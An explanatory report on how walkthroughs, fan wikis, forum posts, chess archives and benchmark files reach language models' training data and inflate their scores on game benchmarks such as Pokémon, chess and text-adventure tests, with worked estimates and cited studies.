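# How public discussion of a game inflates language models' scores on game benchmarks

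## What does a game benchmark measure, and when is its score inflated?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large body of text and other data, much of it from the web. Researchers then compare trained models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring rule. In a game benchmark, the model plays one or more games, such as chess, Tetris or a Nintendo platformer, and its score depends on how well it plays.

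Games make convenient tests because they cost little to run, have clear outcomes, and usually come with human results for comparison. But players have spent decades publishing rules, maps, opening theory and walkthroughs (step-by-step written solutions), and much of this writing is on the web, where training corpora come from. So a model may play a game well partly because it was trained on what players wrote about it.

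### From play to a score

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple harness for its 70 short text games. The harness sends the model a description of the task and the starting state, and the model answers with exactly one legal action. The harness then applies the action, adds the new state to the conversation and prompts the model again, until the game ends.

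Other harnesses give the model more help. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests models on six popular video games, offers one module that turns the screen into text (such as "Box at (2,3)") and another that keeps a record of recent moves and lessons from past failures. Without these modules, and leaving out text-only models, 60% of runs beat random play, compared with 86.7% with them. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

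The simplest score is a win rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games that Battleday and colleagues wrote, and the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B won one. When players compete against each other, as in chess, testers can compute a rating that rises with every win, and rises more when the opponent was strong. In long games, a model may play for hours without finishing, so testers count the milestones it reached or measure the distance it covered. In Super Mario Bros., for example, *lmgame-Bench* records how far to the right Mario gets.

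Speed is a finer measure than milestones. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) counts the frames, or single screen images, that pass before a model reaches its goal. Three models reached the first badge in its Pokémon test, which a milestone count would score as a tie, but the fastest took 160,021 frames and the slowest 477,140. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, counts actions instead. According to *Schema* (2026), its scoring formula compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players, gives later levels more weight, and applies a quadratic penalty when the model needs more actions than the people did.

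How much prior knowledge raises a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Under a win rate, a model that explores for a long time and then wins scores the same as one that knew how to win from the start. If the rule rewards using fewer actions or frames, the model with prior knowledge scores higher. Battleday and colleagues chose not to score efficiency because they did not want to penalise experimentation.

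### What testers want to learn from it

Testers use games such as Sokoban to assess a language model's more general abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration (getting information by acting), modelling (turning observations into predictions), setting goals without instructions, and planning. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model learns from experience separately from how well it plays. Each model plays each of 20 new games over several episodes. The researchers record its best and average scores, and how much its score rises between the early and late episodes. These measures can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score (80.1 on a normalised scale, against 72.5 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max), but Qwen improved slightly more, by 25.2 points against 23.0.

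In these games, the improvement seems to come from experience. Li and colleagues found that the model Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points when it kept nothing from one episode to the next, and 16.9 points when it kept full records of earlier episodes. But their games are new and have deliberately odd rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion). If scores rose the same way in a famous game, Li and colleagues point out, nobody could tell whether the model had learned a rule by playing or already knew it.

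The same difficulty affects every other ability on the list. To infer planning from a high score, a tester has to assume that a player without planning would have scored low. That assumption is fair for a person playing a game for the first time, but poor for a model whose training data may contain the answer. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, similarly argue that a model that has seen a written exam does not show what a person shows by passing it on the first attempt.

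Recall also does not have to be word for word. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models facing a school mathematics problem, one that has seen three problems of that style and one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason through several steps, while the second can complete a familiar pattern even though this exact problem is new to it.

### Four levels of overlap

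Here, overlap means that the training corpus contains material about the test game. Overlap becomes contamination when it lets a model score points without the ability that testers want to measure. Whether this happens depends on the test as much as on the training material, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

Battleday and colleagues hide the rules of their games, since finding them is the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no strategy or moves, it won 69. This experiment is not itself a case of overlap, because the researchers put the rules in the prompt, but it shows how much knowing the rules can raise a score. In a chess benchmark, knowing the rules is harmless because every tester expects a player to know them.

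**General strategy.** Players of 2048, a puzzle of sliding number tiles, commonly advise each other to keep the largest tile in a corner. *lmgame-Bench* treats overlap with training data as negligible for 2048, Tetris, Candy Crush and Sokoban because these games have far too many possible positions for a corpus to cover. This argument holds for positions but not for the corner advice, which fits in one sentence and applies to a vast number of positions that no one has recorded. How much the advice raises a model's score is a separate question.

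**The solution to a particular state or puzzle.** In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, the player has to catch witnesses in contradictions, and fans have put transcripts of the dialogue online. *lmgame-Bench* found that models whose output more closely matched those transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared once the testers masked names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, so recall is the more likely explanation for it. The correlation alone would be weak evidence of recall, since a stronger model might both remember more and reason better.

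**The benchmark's own materials.** The two predecessors of ARC-AGI-3 consist of grid puzzles in which each colour is stored as a whole number. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. That seems right, but knowing the colours earns no points, so this does not show how much the exposure helped.

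These levels correspond only roughly to an older classification from language processing. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, had in mind tests in which people label texts by hand, for example by marking every name in a news story, and a model must reproduce the labels. They distinguish three types of contamination:

- *Guideline contamination*: the model has seen the instructions that the human labellers followed. In a game, the rules come closest.
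- *Raw-text contamination*: the model has seen the texts, but without labels. A game's script or screens would be the counterpart, as long as nothing in them tells the player what to do.
- *Annotation contamination*: the model has seen the labels themselves. A walkthrough resembles this, and so does a recorded solution to a benchmark's own level.

General strategy fits none of the three well. A piece of good advice helps a little in thousands of positions, rather than giving the answer to one item as a label does. Even a model that has memorised a walkthrough still has to recognise where it is in the game and carry out the next step, whereas a memorised label only has to be repeated.

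Sainz and colleagues also distinguish between the part of a dataset reserved for the final test and the part meant for practice, and this distinction applies to game benchmarks. Exposure to the test part ruins the experiment, while exposure to the practice part does less damage because models that all trained on it can still be compared with each other. However, no one can say that those models handled an unfamiliar task. Many game benchmarks have a similar division between published games and a private test set. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, has 25 public games and 110 that its makers do not release for general research.

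### Inflation, and the number nobody can observe

Inflation is the part of a score that would disappear if the model had never met material about the game:

inflation = (score obtained) − (score the same model would get without the overlap)

If a model wins 60 games out of 100 and would have won 45 without the overlap, the inflation is 15 percentage points. The inflation is zero if the overlapping text didn't help the model, and negative if it made the model play worse.

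The second term, the score the model would have got without public discussion of the game, is hard to measure. Someone would have to train the model again from the start on a corpus with no rulebooks, forum threads or walkthroughs for that game. Corpora run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), training is expensive, and the developers of the leading commercial models keep their corpora secret, so outsiders cannot even check how much of this material a model was trained on. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) concludes that, without knowledge of the corpus, crediting a performance to generalisation "remains inherently speculative". I'd add that even a developer with unlimited money could not isolate the effect exactly, because removing all writing about chess would also remove whatever else that writing taught the model.

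Every published estimate of inflation therefore uses a substitute for the missing number. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate how much web exposure added to models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For science and engineering, they multiply the reported accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions they found online (0.181) and by a factor of 0.4, which gives about 5.4 percentage points. They took the factor from an earlier method rather than measuring it on these models, and using 0.2 instead would halve the estimate. With games, testers can instead compare a well-known game with a similar but little-documented one, as Fujinuma and colleagues do with Super Mario and the open-source platformer SuperTux. This is a real measurement, but the two games also differ in ways other than how well known they are.

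An inflated score can still be accurate. If a model finishes a level by following a route it remembers, it has finished the level, and anyone can replay the run and count the frames. The score is enough for someone who only wants that level finished. The mistake is to take the result as evidence of planning and expect the model to do as well in a game that nobody has written about.

### Goodhart's law and the two ways to a distorted score

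Discussions of misleading benchmarks often invoke Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks started to set targets for the money supply, choosing whichever measure of it had so far moved most steadily with national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed Britain's experience at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first to contain the law. He remarked, as a joke, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to his later account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), the relationship with national income broke down worst for the measures that central banks had picked as targets.

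The better-known version of Goodhart's law is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Writers on AI sometimes credit her sentence to Goodhart, as *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) does.

Developers who want a higher score can weaken the link between a benchmark's score and the ability it is meant to measure. But much of the overlap between training data and benchmarks arises without any such pressure. The people who wrote walkthroughs in 2003 were helping other players, and a web crawler collected their pages along with everything else. Even a benchmark's own data can get in by accident. Sainz and colleagues recount that a bug in a filter let several benchmarks into the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3, and that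 parts of another, BIG-bench, were accidentally included in GPT-4's, after which OpenAI stopped testing the model on it.

Developers can also target a benchmark deliberately. OpenAI added parts of the practice sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. It disclosed this and did nothing underhand, but the GSM-8K result no longer showed how the model handled an unfamiliar kind of problem. Training for a benchmark can also build real ability. *lmgame-Bench* reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Sokoban and Tetris improved results on other games and on separate planning tasks. Some of the added points then reflect skill that carries over, and some may reflect familiarity with the test.

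Accidental and deliberate exposure distort the score in the same way, since each lets the model earn points without the ability being tested. They are also hard to tell apart from outside. *ARC-AGI-3* says only that exposure to the older ARC puzzles came about "either incidentally or intentionally". The difference matters more to people who design tests. Sharma and Chopra, who test models on obscure programming languages rather than games, rely on two protections. Their languages have between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, which makes accidental overlap small. The languages also have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train on them. An obscure game limits accidental overlap too, but developers gain a reason to train on it if a prominent benchmark adopts it and they begin to care about the score.

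## How does public talk about a game get into training data?

Most public writing about games reaches language models through general copies of the web, so developers don't have to select it. The main free source is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software visits web pages and saves their contents. Its May 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026). The archive includes 668 million addresses that the crawler had never visited, so a walkthrough posted in spring can be in an archive by early summer.

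Developers combine many of these archives and discard most of the pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 archives, running to the end of 2024, and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, non-English text and duplicates. Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training mix. The rest includes academic PDFs (13.6%), GitHub code (6.89%), papers from the preprint site arXiv (0.86%), and Wikipedia and Wikibooks (0.04%).

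This list has no category for games. Writing about games is spread across all the categories, so measuring how much there is requires sorting the pages by subject.

### Wikis, guides and forums

Fan wikis are the easiest source of public talk about games to count. Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl saved 1.45 million pages from fandom.com, which hosts wikis about games, films and television. Fandom.com was the fifth-largest site in the crawl, with a third as many pages as all of Wikipedia. The top 500 also includes smaller gaming sites, such as the Taiwanese forum gamer.com.tw (119,000 pages) and a site for Grand Theft Auto V modifications (86,000).

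Counting sites misses the guides that people post on blogs and general forums. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo et al., 2025) sorted pages by their content instead. A large language model labeled a sample of pages by topic and format, and a small classifier trained on those labels then sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Games made up 3.0% of the tokens, or about six billion. The category includes board games and gambling as well as video games. The 3.0% is an estimate, because the classifier agreed with the larger model on 93.5% of the pages where that model was confident. *Olmix* (Chen et al., 2026) puts the games pages in DCLM, a much larger web corpus, at about 230 billion tokens.

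How much of this discussion a model trains on depends on the developer's quality filter, a program that scores web pages and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages higher if they have educational value, while the DCLM filter scores them higher if they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

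| Kind of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Comment sections and forums (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials (format) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Transcripts of speech (format) | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Two developers who start from the same crawl can thus have shares of game text that differ almost eightfold, even if neither thought about games. The three format rows cover every subject, so a tutorial may explain a boss fight or give a recipe.

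### Reddit

Reddit users discuss almost every game people play, and their posts have influenced training data in several ways besides direct copying, including through links. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A guide on an obscure personal site could get in because players on Reddit recommended it. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) lists OpenWebText2's source weight in the Pile as 10.0%.

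Reddit also influences which text quality filters keep. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier partly on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The DCLM filter in the table above draws on the same collection. This may partly explain why the filter raises the share of forum pages and games, since a helpful answer about a game reads much like a helpful answer about anything else.

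Direct copying has become harder to trace. Reddit is one of the most visited sites in the world, but it is not among the 500 largest sites in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. This is probably because Common Crawl follows robots.txt, the file a site uses to list pages that crawlers should skip. A later ban does not affect older archives. Reddit also signed agreements in 2024 to license its posts to Google and OpenAI.

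Reddit has sued other companies over scraping. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, in a case involving 100,000 alleged visits by bots. In another suit, Reddit accuses the scraping company SerpApi of taking its posts and selling them to the AI search company Perplexity for training. A Manhattan judge largely declined to dismiss that suit (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The posts allegedly came from Google's search results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). If so, forum threads can reach a training corpus through a search engine even when the forum blocks crawlers. These allegations concern how posts were collected and don't establish which threads any model learned from.

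### Archives of recorded games

Chess has far more recorded play than discussion. Players store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format with a few header lines in square brackets followed by the moves in order, so a language model can train on them like any other text. *The Chess Transformer* (2020), an early attempt to teach language models chess from such records, used an archive of 2.19 million games by players rated above 2,000 Elo, the level of a strong club player.

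Much more chess data is available. *ChessGPT* (2023) collected three million games between chess programs, along with 3.2 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess. The puzzles are closer to an answer key than the games are, because each one pairs a position with its solution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used only faster games played on Lichess in 2022 and still had 54 billion tokens after filtering. For comparison, Olmo 3's training mix contains 50.8 billion tokens of arXiv papers. The comparison is rough because different models split text into tokens differently, but one year of chess on one website is clearly a lot of text, even for a training corpus.

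Sites usually offer these archives as large compressed files, which an ordinary web crawl is unlikely to unpack, so a developer who wants them generally has to download them deliberately. OpenAI evidently did. According to an appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only those with players rated 1,800 or higher.

The rating threshold means that someone selected games by the strength of the players, so GPT-4 did not learn chess only from scattered articles and forum posts. The paper gives this exposure as a reason to expect good results on chess puzzles before any further training. It does not give the number of games, which would be needed to work out how many positions in a chess benchmark were already in the training data.

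### Code, papers and the benchmark's own files

Programmers have published solvers for Sokoban, 2048 and many other puzzles. GitHub repositories also hold copies of games with their level files, and sometimes solutions. GitHub makes up 7.6% of the Pile by weight, according to *Adaptive Data Optimization*, and a similar share of Olmo 3's mix. Unlike a walkthrough, a solver describes a method that works on every level, but a model has to carry out that method itself unless the harness lets it run code.

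Game benchmarks are often on GitHub. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, looked for two well-known ones in open corpora. The first, Jericho, consists of classic text adventures such as Zork, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. Using a fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences in wording, they found Zork and other Jericho games in C4, a cleaned web corpus. The second, TextWorld, generates a new adventure for each test so that nobody can memorise it. They found traces of its entire repository in The Stack, a large corpus of code. A model that has seen the generator may have learned the patterns in TextWorld's puzzles, which Alrashed and colleagues describe as stereotyped, even if the repository contains no generated adventures.

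Papers about a benchmark are another route, since they tend to print the prompt, some example levels and excerpts of play. Olmo 3's arXiv collection stops in April 2023, so it cannot include a paper on a later benchmark, but its academic PDFs, a much bigger part of the mix, run to December 2024. The web crawl also brings in blog posts and news coverage, which increase as a benchmark gets more attention. Some testers rely on material newer than the training data, but Alrashed and colleagues warn that this time gap is shrinking as developers train on more recent copies of the web.

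### Speech and machine-written text

Players also explain games aloud in long videos, and transcripts of these can end up in training data. YouTube subtitles make up only 0.6% of the Pile, and transcripts of all kinds were 2.5% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Neither figure separates game videos from lectures, interviews and films. Transcripts also leave out the picture, so an instruction like "jump here, then go left" is of little use to a model. But if a game is mostly dialogue, a transcript of someone playing it may contain nearly all of the game.

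More recently, text about games has also entered training data through the writing of earlier models. After the main phase of training, the Olmo team ran a shorter phase, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which was synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit posts. A model that rewrites a forum thread as a quiz keeps the facts but changes the wording. Developers can also generate text about a game by having a program play it and a language model comment on the moves.

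Alrashed and colleagues tried this with a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, and a card game they had designed. They trained the model on 2,000 generated examples of expert play with commentary, mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against a fairly weak computer opponent rose from 16% to 30%. This is good evidence that a small amount of machine-written game text can raise a score, but the experiment overstates the effect of training on a web crawl. One example in five was about the game, whereas 2,000 examples would be a tiny fraction of the billions of documents in a real corpus. Some of the gain may also come from learning to give moves in the required format, because the test harness played a random move whenever it could not parse the model's answer.

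### Why popular games leave a stronger trace

A model can usually repeat little of a passage that appears once in trillions of training tokens. Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition changes this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They gave open models the beginnings of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued them exactly for 50 tokens. The share of passages the models reproduced grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Larger models reproduced more than smaller ones.

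Developers now remove most exact copies. The Olmo team found that 67% of its filtered web documents were exact duplicates of others, and then removed 23% of what was left because those pages were nearly identical to others. It then deliberately repeated its best material in the training mix. The GitHub collection, for example, contains 137 billion tokens but makes up 409 billion tokens of the mix, so the model trained on an average piece of code about three times.

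Removing duplicates from training data still leaves many pages about a popular game. If a hundred players each explain the same puzzle in their own words, no duplicate filter will merge their pages. More recent work suggests that such varied text still helps a model to memorise. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2025) that a passage with some words replaced could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Independent explanations differ from one another far more than those passages did, so the figure does not apply to them directly. But it does mean that counting only exact copies understates how often the same content appears in training data.

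Both of these studies tested whether models reproduce text, not whether they play well. The two abilities are most directly linked where a move is itself a piece of text. Every standard chess game starts from the same position, and millions of recorded games share their first few moves. Archives therefore repeat these openings many times, while a position from late in a long game may occur only once. In this report, familiar positions are those that appear often in recorded play or public discussion. A popular game has many more of them than an obscure one.

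### What decontamination removes

Many developers try to remove test material from their training corpora, a step called decontamination. In the standard method, a program searches the corpus for every run of, say, eight consecutive words from the test, and deletes or flags the documents that contain a match. This works well for finding copies of an exam paper.

Suppose a benchmark includes a text adventure in which the player must escape from a house, and its files contain this solution: "Light the lamp, go down to the cellar and turn the third wheel twice." The training corpus contains three documents about the game.

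| Document in the corpus | Shares eight words in a row? | Gives the solution away? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the benchmark's file | Yes | Yes |
| A walkthrough: "Bring a light downstairs. You want wheel number three; give it two turns." | No | Yes |
| A forum answer: "It's the third one. Twice. Took me ages." | No | Yes, to anyone who has read the question |

The program deletes the first document and keeps the other two. Searching for shorter runs of words would not solve the problem, because a search for "the third" would match many unrelated documents as well as the forum answer.

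Reddy M and Karmakar had the same difficulty with exam questions. They searched the web for 513 questions and counted one as contaminated only if the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By that standard, 13.8% were contaminated, but the correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3%. Some of the extra cases must be coincidences, since a short answer can turn up on any page, while others are likely to be explanations of the same problem in different words. Reddy M and Karmakar also point out that solution write-ups and teaching materials can preserve a problem's structure without its text.

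Matching is even harder for games, because there may be no fixed text to match. A game benchmark, unlike an exam, often produces its situations as the model plays, so nobody can list them all in advance. The notation can also differ. A chess archive stores the moves that led to a position, while a test may show that position as a diagram or a list of squares, so the two can have no words in common.

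A developer could remove walkthroughs by deleting every page about the game, but few would want to, because people expect chatbots to answer questions about games well. So if a developer describes a corpus as "decontaminated", copies of certain files are probably gone, but this is weak evidence that the model was not trained on pages about the game.

### Looking up a guide during the test

If the harness gives a model a search tool, the model can look up a walkthrough during a game and follow it, even if it doesn't remember one from training. Like overlap, this can raise the score because other players have already done the work, but it calls for different precautions.

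Lookup depends on what is online on the day of the test, so it works even for a game released last week, after the model's training ended. It also works for an obscure game with only one guide. That guide would have little effect among trillions of training tokens, but a single search may find it. Testing on an obscure game can therefore protect well against overlap without protecting against lookup.

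Lookup is much easier to control than overlap with the training data. The tester can disconnect the model from the web, or read the log to see which pages it opened. Running the same model with and without search also directly measures how much the guides added. Testers can't do the same for training, because a disconnected model keeps what it has learned. A test without web access therefore rules out lookup, but it doesn't show whether the training data overlapped with the test.

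### What outsiders cannot know about closed corpora

The detailed figures above come almost entirely from open corpora. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, divides the training data into only four parts: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. It also reports that Meta reduced the share of categories over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Llama 3's weights are free to download, but it is not publicly known whether Meta's classifier put game guides in that category. OpenAI's disclosure about chess is more specific, but it concerns one game and a model from 2023.

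Training data drawn from a broad sample of the web almost certainly includes pages about famous games such as chess, Pokémon or Tetris, unless the developer made a special effort to exclude them. Testers can infer this from the open corpora, but they cannot use those corpora to determine whether a particular walkthrough passed a closed developer's filters, how many versions of it were in the training data, or whether the developer bought or generated extra material about the game.

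The effect of text about a game on test results depends on more than its share of the training data. The Olmo team kept material written as tasks, such as questions with answers, out of the main phase of training and used it only in later stages, partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on test results. A few thousand worked examples of a game, added late, could therefore affect scores more than a much larger number of forum posts from the original crawl, yet they would barely show in a table of the corpus by source.

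## How does knowing a game from text raise a model's score?

Someone starting an unfamiliar adventure game has to work out what the goal is, where to go, how to open a locked door, and whether a grey shape is a shop or a rock. Players who have finished the game publish guides with these answers, and a model trained on the guides can skip some of that work.

Some of the clearest examples come from Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches creatures and trains them to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders, and finally faces a group of experts called the Elite Four. Pokémon Blue, which some testers use instead, is nearly the same game.

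### What recalled text replaces

A model that remembers a guide to a game already knows what to aim for. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that played Pokémon Red using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and a harness that kept notes, a map and a list of aims. The agent received the name of the game and the milestones common to the whole series, such as getting a first Pokémon, but no directions. On the first screen, it set the subgoal "Trigger the Prof. Oak cutscene by attempting to walk out of Pallet Town". A newcomer would also want to leave the house and look around, but would not know that walking out of town triggers a scene.

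A model with a known destination also has less to explore. It doesn't need to enter every house or talk to every villager, so it uses fewer actions and has more of its budget left for later parts of the game. (A remembered chess opening saves calculation in a similar way.)

Guides are most useful where a game's rules are arbitrary, because general knowledge can't predict them. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) showed this with people who had never played Frostbite, an Atari game with ice floes, fish, birds and an igloo. The 71 people who started playing right away averaged 356 points in their first attempt. Another 72 read the original manual first and averaged 1,848, which the others needed about five minutes of play to reach.

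A third group played a version with the birds and fish blurred into blobs, and scored about the same as the people who saw them clearly. Tsividis and colleagues point out that recognising a bird doesn't help much in Frostbite, where birds push the player around, which real birds can't do. The manual helped because it described what each object does in this game.

Recalled text may also help a model identify what is on the screen. A Game Boy picture is only 160 by 144 pixels, and a model that has read which buildings are in a town has a better chance of recognizing one from a few dark squares. There is less evidence for this, partly because many harnesses identify what is on the screen for the model. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of commercial video games, gives the model map details, coordinates and the inventory in Pokémon Red, so knowing what the buildings look like can't add much.

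### A drink for the guards of Saffron City

Partway through Pokémon Red, guards block all the gates to Saffron City, where the player can win the sixth badge. According to the *Saffron City* page of Bulbapedia, a fan-written encyclopedia, the guards are thirsty and will open every gate in return for one drink from the department store in Celadon City. GPT-5 could already explain this when Ashok and colleagues asked it how to clear the game. Its answer included buying a Fresh Water from a vending machine on the store's roof and giving it to the guards.

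To see how much that saves, suppose an uninformed player could be carrying any of 30 kinds of item, including the drinks, and knows of 40 people or places where an item might do something. These illustrative numbers give 30 × 40 = 1,200 combinations. Three drinks work at each of four gates, so 12 combinations succeed. A player who tried combinations at random, without repeating any, would need an average of (1,200 + 1) / (12 + 1), or about 92, attempts to find one that works.

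| What the player knows | Combinations left | Combinations that work | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 12 | 92 |
| This gate needs some item | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| This guard wants a drink | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The answer from a guide | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing 1,200 combinations with a single step exaggerates the advantage of knowing the solution, because the game gives a hint. esports.gg's *How to get through to Saffron City in Pokémon FireRed & LeafGreen* reports that the guards in the remakes say, "Gee, I'm thirsty, though!" A player who understands a hint like this needs no more attempts at the gate than a model that has memorised the solution.

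But the hint doesn't reveal where to buy a drink. If there are 60 floors to search and only one has a vending machine, finding it takes about 30 visits on average (again an illustrative figure). A model that already knows the location makes one trip. So for a player who notices the hint, most of the steps saved come from knowing where to go.

The recalled fact also has to belong to the right version of the game. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon Blue, repeatedly became convinced that it needed an item called Tea and spent many hours looking for it. The guards want Tea in the remakes, but the item doesn't exist in the original. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. It then avoided several such mistakes, but the instruction may also have held it back at a few critical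 places. If so, recalled facts had been helping it elsewhere.

### How milestones turn knowledge into points

Milestone scoring gives a model credit for reaching set points in a game, whether it found the way itself or remembered it. Even a short stretch of play can include many milestones. In the Pokémon test by Fujinuma and colleagues, a run passes 13 before it reaches the first badge.

In a game with locked gates, a single fact can add much more than one milestone to a model's score, because it gives the model a chance at everything behind the gate. A model that never works out that the guards want a drink can't enter Saffron City, so it scores nothing for the sixth badge, even if it would have fought well for it.

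A small calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose a game has ten milestones in a fixed order. For each one, the model has to find out what to do, which it manages with probability *q*, and then carry it out, with probability *r*. The first failure ends the run. The expected number of milestones is then

*qr* + (*qr*)² + … + (*qr*)¹⁰

The table compares a model that finds out what to do half the time with one that always knows, using invented probabilities.

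| Chance of carrying out a step | Finds out half the time | Always knows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 milestones | 5.9 milestones |
| 30% | 0.2 milestones | 0.4 milestones |

The same knowledge adds about five milestones to the skilled model's score and a quarter of a milestone to the clumsy one's. A model needs both knowledge and skill at every step, so inflation can be largest in models that are otherwise good at playing. Real games are less strict because a model can usually try again after a failure, but a time limit has a similar effect.

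*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured how much written hints help models play 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A model's score is the percentage of essential puzzles and story points it gets through in at most 500 steps, averaged over the games. Each model played once without help and once with the official hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints, not complete walkthroughs.

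| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 6.1 points |

This is direct evidence that text about a game can help a model reach many milestones. The weaker models gained least, which is consistent with the calculation above, but this may be because they were worse at finding the relevant hint in a long document.

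These gains do not measure inflation, however. A booklet in the prompt is complete and easy to consult, while a model may remember only parts of what it saw in training. The scores without hints may also include some recall, since the games are decades old and Alrashed and colleagues found one of them, Zork, in a public training corpus.

### A quiz on four Pokémon games

Ashok and colleagues compared two official games with two fan-made ones to find out how much models know before they start playing. Pokémon Brown is a modified version of Red with a new region, Rijon, and new towns and routes. Pokémon Prism modifies Crystal, a later official game, and is set mainly in the Naljo region. The fan-made games look and play much like the originals, but people have written far less about them.

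The researchers wrote 100 short-answer questions for each game about facts a player needs to progress, such as what triggers an event, which item is required or how two places connect. One question about Red is which item lets the player identify the ghosts in Pokémon Tower (the Silph Scope). One about Brown is what happens when the player first enters Gravel Town (Professor Tim appears and takes the player to his laboratory). Each model received one question at a time, without web access. People then graded the answers and gave no credit for partly correct ones.

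| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Every model did better on the official games than on the fan-made ones, by between 48.5 and 83 percentage points when each pair of games is combined. The gap between the best and worst models was 39.5 points on the official games but only 17 on the fan-made ones, where three of the four models were within two points of each other.

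The exact percentages depend on the grading method. A language model graded the same answers more strictly, which lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score from 92% to 67% on Red and from 13% to 4% on Brown. The gap between official and fan-made games remained large for every model.

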